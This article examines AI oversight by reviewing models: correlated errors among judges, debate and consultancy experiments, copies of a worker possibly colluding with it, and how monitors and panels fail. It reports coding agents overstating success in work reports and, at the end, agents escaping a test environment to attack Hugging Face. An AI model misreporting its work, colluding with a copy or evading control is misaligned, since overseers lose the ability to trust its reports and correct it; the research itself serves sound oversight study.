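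Extra checks can even do harm, because checkers also reject good work. In an example from Han, half the answers are right to begin with, and a check accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Among answers that pass every check, the share that are right rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after twenty. It falls because some wrong answers pass almost every time but hardly any right ones do, so a long series of checks removes right answers faster than wrong ones.

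### A reviewer from another company

A different model might have different blind spots. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 30 pieces of work from *Cross-Context Review*, with their 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces, according to the run logs. Song had three models from two other companies review them as well: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

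Used alone, other models were not clearly better reviewers than Claude. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.3%, against 28.6% for Claude in a fresh context, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%. Claude scored 21.7% when it reviewed its work a second time in the same conversation, the only approach that did significantly worse than Claude in a fresh context.

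Different models found partly different errors. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52% to 62%, compared with 37% to 46% for a review by Claude and one by another model. Claude's reviews in its original conversation and in a fresh context overlapped by 60%, so changing the context hardly changed which errors it found.

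One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). Much of this gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. The GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that wasn't significant.

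Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the pair should have found about 96 errors instead of 85.

These figures are rough. Claude found between 29 and 56 errors in a fresh context, depending on the run, and the headline comparison uses one of the better runs. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by line number and keyword. The answer key was in Korean, while most of Claude's reviews in the headline run were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. However, a test with Claude's natural mistakes instead of planted ones might favour the outside reviewer more.

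The best choice of reviewer may also depend on the type of work. On code, Claude in a fresh context had the highest F1 of any reviewer at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On documents, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude 24.5%.

### Nine judges, about two votes

If two models share many errors, a larger panel will too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label about a thousand items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

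The average correlation between two judges' errors, written ρ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, this gives 2.18. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

The problem seems to extend beyond one test. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither, so using the best model from each company may not fix the problem.

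Even a different type of checker can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic judge. Language models repeated 96% of one decision model's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected from their usual tendencies. Human raters had also disagreed on some of those cases, so the answer key may be partly responsible.

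A simple explanation for all of this is that some questions are hard for every model. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) examined 27,842 test items and found substantial agreement between models, with a median of 0.498 after correcting for chance. Once the analysis allowed for the difficulty of each item, the remaining correlation was about zero. A later test with ten models still found a small correlation between families. The report comes from a small research outfit and warns against using its results as a rule for real systems.

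Han's limit holds whatever makes *a* vary, so shared difficulty doesn't make a panel of copies any better. But the cause of the variation does affect what a company should do instead of adding copies. A model from another company may catch a defect that Claude misses because of a quirk of its training, but will probably miss one that Claude misses because nothing in the changed lines points to the refund routine.

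*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compares human reviews of 1,404 machine-learning conference submissions with reviews of the same papers by panels of up to eight models from different families. Because people and models reviewed the same papers, difficulty can't easily explain the results. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's as well as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. Even their pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

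The reviewers also went through the later stages of conference review, including the authors' reply and a discussion. They changed their views together, and their shared errors persisted. Mueller tried six remedies, such as more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

However, Mueller measures error against human opinion, and human reviewers aren't always right. If all the models valued something that people overlook, that would also count as a shared error. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) judge AI reviews of journal articles to be better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Both results can be true, because a model can write an excellent first review and still add little as the eighth reviewer.

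### When the panel votes or reads the same report

In the calculations above, any one checker could stop a change. That rule catches the most defects but also produces the most false alarms, so many systems take a vote instead. In the Beta(1,4) case, three copies deciding by majority pass 14.3% of defects, compared with 2.9% when each has a veto. Enlarging a majority-vote panel has limited benefit, because any defect that more than half of the copies would pass becomes more likely to get through as the panel grows. In this example, 6.25% of defects are of that kind.

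Reviewers on a panel may also all see the same misleading message. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) describes six open-weight models that judged whether items were harmful, first alone and then after a message from a peer. When the peer gave the wrong label, the average reviewer's false alarm rate was 87.5%, compared with 56.5% when the peer was silent. The panel's rate rose from 43.0% to 100% because it decided by majority vote, which overrides the few reviewers who disagree with the rest.

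The worker's report could affect reviewers the way that message did if they all read it before voting. But the effect in this experiment occurred mostly in false alarms, where a peer called harmless items harmful. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that a report calling a defective change sound would lead to false acceptance.

### What a copy can find with evidence

A model may still be able to find its own errors. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for using copies as reviewers. Ten instances of a model attempted the same long office task, such as writing a financial report from a folder of files, and then the same model checked the results.

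Agreement among Claude Opus 4.8's ten attempts was a poor guide to correctness. On tasks from banking, law and consulting, 34% of the values on which all ten attempts agreed were wrong. Disagreement was more useful, because when the attempts gave different values, at least one was right 74% of the time. The most common value was right only 47% of the time, so a vote would often have discarded a correct answer.

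Zhang and colleagues therefore split the review into two jobs, each done by an instance with its own context. One looks for points where the attempts differ and checks the source files to settle them. The other looks for evidence against the points they all agree on. In an example from the paper, two attempts take a company's revenue from a draft and report 100 million, while a third uses the final report and gets 120 million. The version history shows that the final report replaced the draft. All three attempts give the figure in dollars, and only the second reviewer finds, from the source's labels, that it should be in euros. A third instance with a fresh context then weighs the findings and corrects the report.

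This raised the average score on five benchmarks over a single attempt by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and by 6.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing the best of the ten attempts without revising it accounted for 4.4 and 4.1 of those points. Majority voting raised the average much less.

The reviewing copies succeeded because they checked things the workers had overlooked. Access to the files wasn't enough to make them do this. A checker with the same tools, but without the two-part method or a library of common mistakes, achieved only about half of the gain from choosing. People wrote that library for the main experiments, so some of the improvement came from human knowledge of how such work goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used the same model throughout, so their results don't show how another company's model would have done as a checker with the same tools.

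A test by Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 had three tries at finding each of 21 old bugs in open-source software. It found 11 with only the source code, and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule that the code was breaking. The weights were the same both times, so the model was able to understand most of the bugs it had missed.

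In the payment example, such a rule might be that a refund must equal what the customer paid. A reviewing copy given this rule would have a reason to open the refund file, while five copies without it might all approve the change. But somebody has to know which rule matters, and the researchers knew because they already knew about the bug.

### Code review at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic relies heavily on copies to review its own code. It also sells a version of this system. The product's guide, *Code Review*, describes specialised agents that read a change in the context of the whole code base and comment on the faults they find. Their comments neither approve nor block the change.

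Anthropic's internal process is stricter, according to paddo's summary of How the Claude Code team does code review, a post by Anthropic staff. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Claude also runs the tests, and a subagent with a fresh context reviews the changed lines. More agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding before it goes to the author. A failed test or a separate security review can block the change. A classifier sets how many people must approve it (none, one or two), and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Changes then go out in stages, with a quick way to undo them.

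According to paddo, the number of accepted changes more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that Anthropic later had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is an impressive result for a process in which every automated reviewer is Claude, but much besides the reviews could have changed between the two periods. The model writing the code may have improved, or the changes may have become smaller. The September changes had also had less time to go wrong. The revert rate reflects tests, human approvals and staged releases as well as the reviewing copies, and it includes only faults that someone noticed and fixed by undoing the change. If the number of changes had doubled and the revert rate had fallen by 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth.

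paddo objects that votes by copies aren't independent, and offers his own logs as evidence. Over about five weeks, a second model (Codex, Grok or Gemini) reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed 51 times. In 45 of these reviews it found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one.

Some of the 51 reviews covered the same change. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large change accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews that found serious bugs. Fixes made after earlier rounds may have introduced some of that change's bugs. Claude had reviewed at a medium effort setting, and a small model extracted the counts from the logs. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so they need to be checked, which Claude did here.

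The logs also lack a comparison with a second review by Claude. Any further review finds something the first one missed, as Song's repeated reviews did, so the logs cannot show how many of these bugs took a different model to find.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, made a fairer comparison by holding the cost constant. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 219 changes from open-source projects, allowing $3 for each review. Together the models found 66.2% of the critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best setup that used only one of them. Using both models raised the detection rate by about five percentage points, but they still missed about a third of the critical bugs.

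Larger panels are expensive for what they add. GitHub's cheapest service has four reviewers that vote, costs a median of $0.19 per review and catches an estimated 57% of issues. Its most thorough service has eight reviewers across three models, plus another that checks their findings. It catches an estimated 67% and costs $7.90, about 42 times as much. GitHub tested the two on different sets of changes, so the ten-point difference is approximate.

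The extra reviewer in the thorough service can open files outside the change. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, but another file showed that the app already handled this. Counting the reviewers' votes could not have settled whether the warning was right.

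## What changes when the worker means to mislead?

The bugs in GitHub's comparison were accidental, as were most of the errors in the other experiments. A reviewer's record on accidental errors is a poor guide to how well it will catch errors that a worker is trying to get past it.

Suppose a reviewing copy misses 5% of easy defects and 80% of hard ones, and four out of five accidental defects are easy. It then misses 20% of accidental defects overall. That figure depends on the mix of easy and hard defects that honest mistakes produce. A worker that means to mislead need not produce typical errors. If all its defects were hard ones, the same reviewer would miss 80% of them, even if it were just as careful.

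The account changes too. A misleading worker has no reason to admit that it never looked at refunds, and its assurances are cheap talk.

A reviewing copy can presumably recognise what the worker noticed, so deliberate faults aren't always harder to find. But the 20% figure understates the risk, because it is an average over accidental faults, which hides the bad case a company has to plan for.

### One adviser or two

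Researchers study misleading advice by telling a model which answer to defend. In a *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer to a judge, who can usually ask questions. In a *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves, and Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. A checker that reads a worker's report is also in much the same position.

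The best-known figures come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that only the advisers could read. The advisers could quote from the story, and a program marked whether each quotation matched the text. In the consultancies, the adviser defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds, with the same limit on total length.

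| What the judge had | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, wrong half the time | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposed advisers | 76% | 88% |

A judge that always believed the single adviser would have been right 50% of the time, so the model judges' 54% is barely better than complete trust. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments and also served as one of the judges, so some of these results test whether a model can be misled by a copy of itself.

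Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 cases in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of the adviser, which often quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that refuted it. In 14%, the judge went along with the adviser without seeing plausible evidence. Most of these judges failed because they were missing part of the story, not because they were especially gullible. They couldn't tell an adviser that was hiding contrary evidence from one that had none.

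Khan and colleagues made the advisers more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive. This made the judges more accurate when there were two advisers, because the adviser with the right answer gained more from it, but less accurate when there was only one. With a single adviser, the models already argued well for right answers, so the selection mainly improved their arguments for wrong ones.

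Repeating the judgment didn't help against a single adviser either. Taking the majority verdict from several GPT-4-Turbo judgments raised accuracy by four percentage points in debates, but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancies. Pooling the verdicts of different people raised accuracy in both set-ups, which fits the earlier finding that a model tends to make the same errors when it repeats a check.

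These figures may overstate the judges' ability, because the advisers were models trained to be honest and often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, and they limit their conclusions to cases where the judge can verify evidence. Without the checked quotations, the judges did worse in both set-ups.

### When the adviser chooses its answer

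Khan and colleagues decided by coin toss which answers their advisers defended. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also looked at advisers that defend the answer they would have chosen themselves, a setup called open consultancy. Their study covered nine sets of questions, including sets on mathematics, logic and images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the adviser, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

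When advisers were assigned the answers they argued for, debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it beat having no adviser less reliably. Most judges gained from debate when only the advisers could read the source text. When judges and advisers had the same information, the gain was small or absent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate when it judged a debate between two copies of itself than when it answered alone.

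In open consultancy, the adviser was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. The judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. A judge that always agreed with the adviser would still score 84% on the questions without a hidden text, despite catching none of the adviser's errors. If the adviser were wrong half the time, that judge would score 50%.

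Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at spotting wrong answers the adviser had chosen for itself than wrong answers the researchers had assigned. This seems to contradict the idea that honest errors understate the risk. The researchers suggest that the adviser's own mistakes fell on harder questions. But the assigned errors fell at random, including on questions where the wrong answer was easy to reject, and a worker that meant to mislead would choose where to err. The comparison therefore shows that random falsehoods can be easier to catch than honest mistakes, but not how deliberate faults would compare.

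### What newer studies found

Later work mostly supports the finding that one adviser is worse than two. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy with all five kinds of judge in the study, human and model. It is much less clear that debate helps model judges generally.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges chose an answer, read the arguments and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single adviser defended a true or a false statement, their accuracy didn't change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

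Among the model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was just short of statistical significance. The human judges' accuracy of 57.6% was far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues found. Khan's judges had quotations from a hidden text, whereas Carro and colleagues' debaters had no privileged source, so the gap may be due more to the evidence than to the debating.

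*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a task closer to code review. A worker model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution to a weaker judge that sees both. In the debate version, a critic also states whether it agrees with the solution. Adding the critic made the judge more accurate in three of five model pairings, and cut the share of wrong solutions it accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected about as many correct solutions as it did without the critic. Without a critic, the worker's defence made the judge more likely to agree whether or not the solution was right.

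The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge deferred to it, checking the solution much less often once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The wrong solutions were also honest mistakes by the worker.

The judge's prior knowledge also matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true or false claims to people. When listeners were unsure, the models were equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. False claims were relatively less persuasive to listeners who were already confident of the truth. But confidence alone didn't protect people well, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong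 to begin with.

### Good scores from simple agreement

Some apparent successes of human oversight may come from people deferring to the model. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On MMLU, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. Accuracy was highest when people hadn't talked to the model at all.

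Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's word for it. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers, and the model is right on 70% of the rest. That strategy scores 82% without any assessment of the model's arguments. If the model misled the person on every question they couldn't answer, the score would fall to 40%. (Bowman and colleagues' other test, on long stories that participants had no time to read, showed no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Few participants could have known those answers themselves.)

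In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, which was not a significant difference. Participants would have scored 75% by agreeing with GPT-4 every time.

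After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did have some value. Specialists later judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

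GPT-4 wasn't trying to mislead anyone in this study, yet people who were looking for its errors still missed some of them. The result covers only simple aids for lay judges. Recchia and colleagues didn't test longer debates in their main experiment, and they say little can be concluded from the result about other methods of oversight.

### Judges that hear one side

A checker's record with two opposing arguments may not show how easily a single argument would sway it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 model set-ups as judges in 15 legal cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Four models wrote the arguments, and three of those also served as judges. In the main trials, the judge read one argument for each party, each written by a different model. The more often one advocate won regardless of which party it represented,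 the more the judge depended on the quality of the advocacy.

In a follow-up, each judge first decided a case from the facts alone. It then decided again in a new prompt that added an argument against its first verdict but didn't mention that verdict. Suttle and Lillis also swapped the order of the two parties to see whether that changed the outcome. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Wins for the favoured advocate in the most uneven pairing | Verdict changed after one opposing argument | Verdict changed when the order was swapped |
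|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 11% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 87% | 74% | 24% |
| Magistral Small | 72% | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 82% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano looked like the steadiest judge when there were two advocates, but it changed its verdict 82% of the time when there was only one. Suttle and Lillis conclude that it probably couldn't tell the stronger argument from the weaker one, so its verdicts were partly random and neither advocate gained much. Gemini was steady in both tests. Its 7% rate of changed verdicts may not reflect persuasion, since it departed from its usual verdict 8% of the time even without arguments.

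A reviewing copy that reads only the worker's report hears from just one advocate, so its results in tests with two advocates could falsely reassure a company. But the test cases have no agreed right answer, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. A copy reviewing code can also look for facts that settle the matter.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of changing its verdict rose from 11% to 55% when the prompt included its earlier decision and presented the opposing argument as a user's reply. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 17% to 11%. The way one side's argument is presented therefore affects how easily it sways a judge, and the effect differs between models.

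### Deference or complicity?

In all these experiments the judge was trying to find the right answer, but a reviewing copy of a misaligned worker might not be. Withholding the worker's account helps to distinguish deference from missing information, and should also distinguish deference from complicity.

In the payment example, suppose the checker approved the change after reading that it was "tested and complete". A new instance of the checker then gets the same change and access to the code, but no report and no information about who did the work. If the first approval came from deference, the new instance should judge the change on what it finds. If it came from complicity, removing the report should make no difference, because the checker recognised the fault in the code and deliberately let it through.

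A model's verdicts vary from run to run, so one pair of reviews isn't enough. Suppose a company has the checker review 100 changes with known faults, both with and without the report, and it approves 40 with the report and 25 without it. The report then accounts for a net 15 false acceptances. The 25 approvals without the report may include complicit ones, but also cases where the checker couldn't see the fault or didn't understand it.

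Telling the checker about the fault can help to distinguish an oversight from complicity. A checker that had only missed the refund routine should reject the change once it knows that customers will get back a cent too little. A complicit checker might also reject it, so a rejection doesn't prove innocence. Approving the change without a good reason, despite knowing about the fault, would be much harder to excuse as an oversight.

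The first test also guards against mistaking deference for complicity. In Shehata and Li's experiment, GPT-5.4 often seemed to know that the code it reported was wrong, but it made almost no mistakes when the prompt mentioned no auditors, so by this test the cause was deference.

Research on models that monitor their own copies must consider that the monitor may be complicit, because it has the same weights as the worker and may share the aims it is meant to detect.

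### Which faults a copy may share

Whether a reviewing copy shares the worker's fault depends on where the fault comes from. A misaligned worker's aims come from its weights, which every copy shares, while a compromised worker's aims come from text in its own context.

| Cause of the bad output | Reviewer forked from the worker | Copy with a fresh context | Model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
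| Honest oversight | Likely to share it | May share the blind spot | May share it if the problem is hard for every model |
| Misaligned worker | May share the aim | May share the aim | Has no shared weights to carry the aim |
| Compromised worker | Starts with the outsider's text | Free of it unless it reads the text | Free of it unless it reads the text |

A fresh context helps most when an outsider's planted instructions have compromised the worker, but only if those instructions stay out of the new context. A reviewer that opens the same bug ticket reads the same instructions and, as a copy of the worker, may well respond the same way. The worker's report can also repeat the instructions. In that case, withholding the report would stop the false approvals even though deference didn't cause them, so a company that uses this test for deference should also check whether the report contained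 the instructions.

If a misaligned worker wants a particular flaw to remain in the shop's software, a reviewing copy with the same aim has a reason to approve the change, and doing so would be complicity. If the worker only wants to finish its own task with little effort, the copy gains nothing from the worker's success, but it might still approve the change after a careless look because that is the quickest way to finish the review. Identical weights also don't guarantee identical behaviour, since the reviewer has different instructions and a bad aim may appear in only one role.

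The experiments with assigned answers are closer to the compromised case. When GPT-4-Turbo judged arguments from another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, only the adviser's prompt included the instruction to defend a wrong answer. Even so, the judge was right only about half the time when it had a single adviser. A judge that also aimed to mislead would have had no reason to look for the right answer.

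## What has been seen in real agent work?

In the debate and consultancy experiments, advisers defended false answers because researchers had told them to. Coding agents give false accounts of their work without being told to, often in reports that are mostly true.

### "Done" after 225 passing tests

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions that developers had agreed to log and publish. From 500 randomly chosen sessions, they obtained 435 reports in which an agent described its work on a task. They compared each report with the record of what the agent had done before writing it. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it asserted more than the record could support. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

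Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. Most individual claims were faithful. The error rates that Yang and colleagues published for an automated detector imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims used to evaluate it were unfaithful.

The developers in SWE-chat worked on public projects and adopted the logging tool early, so other developers may see different rates. The collection may also miss many failures, because a developer who discards an agent's work may leave no log.

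In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project. The agent combined the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had taken all of these steps, but it had uploaded the result to the main project instead of the contributor's own copy, which the pull request drew on. The pull request therefore did not change, and the developer noticed because its page still showed the old conflicts.

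A checker could have rerun all 225 tests and found nothing wrong. Specific claims are easier to verify than "tested and complete", but here they were true and the conclusion was still false. To catch the error, a checker would have had to look at the pull request itself.

Other cases have the same structure. One agent reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the previous version. Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and saw it start in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin wouldn't hang, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

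Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated success, 13% misreported an observation, such as a count or the outcome of a check, 12% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8% credited work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version. A few claims fit more than one category. In the largest subgroup, the agent claimed to have finished something when a required part was missing, as when the worker in the payment example overlooks refunds. These shares describe errors that users noticed, and subtler errors may be of other kinds.

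Dealing with the problem after a challenge typically took three more user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time. A few much longer cases raised the average time to nearly 13 minutes.

Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records behind them, and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then built a detector that used the same model to look for the kinds of error they had identified in the challenged claims. The detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were right.

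A capable model with the full record therefore missed two in five unfaithful claims when asked only in general terms to look for them. The detector did better, which fits the earlier finding that Claude Mythos 5 spotted more bugs once it knew which rule the code was breaking. But the two set-ups differed in more than the list of errors, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share mistakes with the detector. Both set-ups also had the agent's whole record, and a reviewer that receives only the worker's final message would have much less evidence.

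The label "unfaithful" describes only a mismatch between report and record, and nothing in the study establishes that an agent meant to deceive anyone.

### Supervisors and the material below them

An orchestrator often has to combine several accounts into one conclusion. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested how eight models handle this in simulations of three institutions. The cases came from real public records, and the researchers altered or generated the subordinates' material. The senior agents could open and search the files but not question anyone. All had a title and a task, and some also had a short list of the role's duties.

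| Senior role | Failure counted | Range across models, task only | Average, task only | Average, with duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference chair | Follows a majority of vague reviews against the real decision | 20–71% | 48% | 28% |
| Judge | States a planted false fact as true | 0–7% | 3% | 3% |
| Committee chair | Cites a witness's claim without either of its limitations | 20–65% | 47% | 33% |

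The conference scenario used 118 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An agent acting as area chair read each paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended whether to accept the paper. A second agent, acting as program chair, made the final decision. Three of the reviews were vague and argued against ICLR's actual decision, while the fourth was detailed and argued for it.

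A chair that sided with the three vague reviews may have reached the same decision from the paper alone. When the models saw only the paper, they disagreed with ICLR's decision 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. The reviews account for none of Claude Opus 5's rate, since it followed the vague majority no more often than its own reading of the papers would predict. They account for 47 of the 71 points for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model.

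When two detailed reviews opposed two vague ones, the chairs chose the detailed side more often than their reading of the paper alone would predict. But enough vague reviews could outweigh a more detailed one. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs followed a vague majority 28% of the time when it was two against one, 53% at three against one and 62% at four against one. Removing the reviews' numerical scores made little difference, so the chairs were responding to the reviewers' arguments and not just averaging their scores.

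The program chair was supposed to be a second safeguard, but it agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 decisions. Even when instructed to overrule a recommendation that merely counted votes, it agreed in 891 of 939. Xie and colleagues conclude that the program chair left the area chair's response to the majority almost unchanged. It is less clear that the recommendation caused this agreement, because the program chair read the same paper and reviews and might have made the same decision without the recommendation.

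In the court scenario, the researchers put a false statement about the case's history into one lawyer's argument and left the official record correct. Judges repeated the error in only 111 of 3,832 rulings. Human readers confirmed just 5 of 15 such rulings in a sample, so the true figure may be lower. This suggests that models rarely adopt a false claim when they can look up the facts, although these were real US Supreme Court cases and a model may have recalled the right answer without checking the record. The judges also seldom pointed out the error, naming and rejecting it in 9% of rulings with the basic instructions and 25% with the list of duties.

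In the parliamentary scenario, a committee chair wrote a report based on evidence from witnesses. Two witnesses each made a claim with two stated limitations, such as a small sample or a short study period. When the chairs cited one of these claims, they left out both limitations about half the time. This rate is uncertain, because three human readers who labelled a sample of the reports got rates from 14% to 85%. The figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often this happens.

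An orchestrator that drops such limitations can make an honest report misleading. Suppose the worker in the payment example reports that its tests pass but that it hasn't looked at refunds. If the orchestrator passes on only "the tests pass", the next checker doesn't get the warning that would have led it to check the refund file.

Missing information can't explain most of these failures, because a typical agent opened every file it had. General ability doesn't explain them well either. GLM-5.3 ranked third among the eight models on a general capability index but last on the combined score for the three roles when given only the task.

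The list of duties helped, but it also reduced agreement with the majority from 99% to 91% when three detailed reviews supported ICLR's decision and one vague review opposed it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from a general distrust of majorities.

### Reading the explanation first

Human reviewers of agent-written code may have a similar problem. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, who include researchers from the University of Oxford and the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, used public documents to model how a typical AI company might use coding agents internally. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) then applies safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to this model. One of these methods looks for ways ordinary variation in people's work can combine into a hazard even though no single part has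 failed.

In Carlucci and colleagues' model, the reviewer receives the agent's code and explanation together, and reads the explanation before the code or alongside it. The explanation sets the reviewer's expectations, and the reviewer then confirms that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. They call this "rationale-anchored review" and argue that it would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

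Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* presents this as something reviewers tend to do, but the paper is more cautious. The researchers worked from descriptions of how companies are supposed to operate, used a language model to help come up with candidate patterns, and didn't observe any reviews. They say that only data from inside the companies could show how strong the effect is. The idea is still a hypothesis for human code reviewers, though a plausible one, especially since a worker's defence made model judges in Elasky and colleagues' study more likely to agree whether or not the solution was right.

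The same analysis suggests that a separate monitor may act too late to help. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitor reviews almost all of the company's internal coding sessions, but only about 30 minutes after they end. By then, someone may already have accepted a change based on the code, its explanation and the developer's approval.

An agent's mistakes can also affect later reviews. Carlucci and colleagues point out that agents write tests and documentation as well as code, and that later agents and reviewers use these to judge what is normal. In the payment example, the worker might add a test for the three instalments but none for refunds. If later reviewers take the passing test to mean that instalments work, they are relying on the first worker's account, even if nobody has read it in a long time.

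### The Hugging Face transcripts

The most detailed published account of models reviewing other models' misconduct comes from an attack in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

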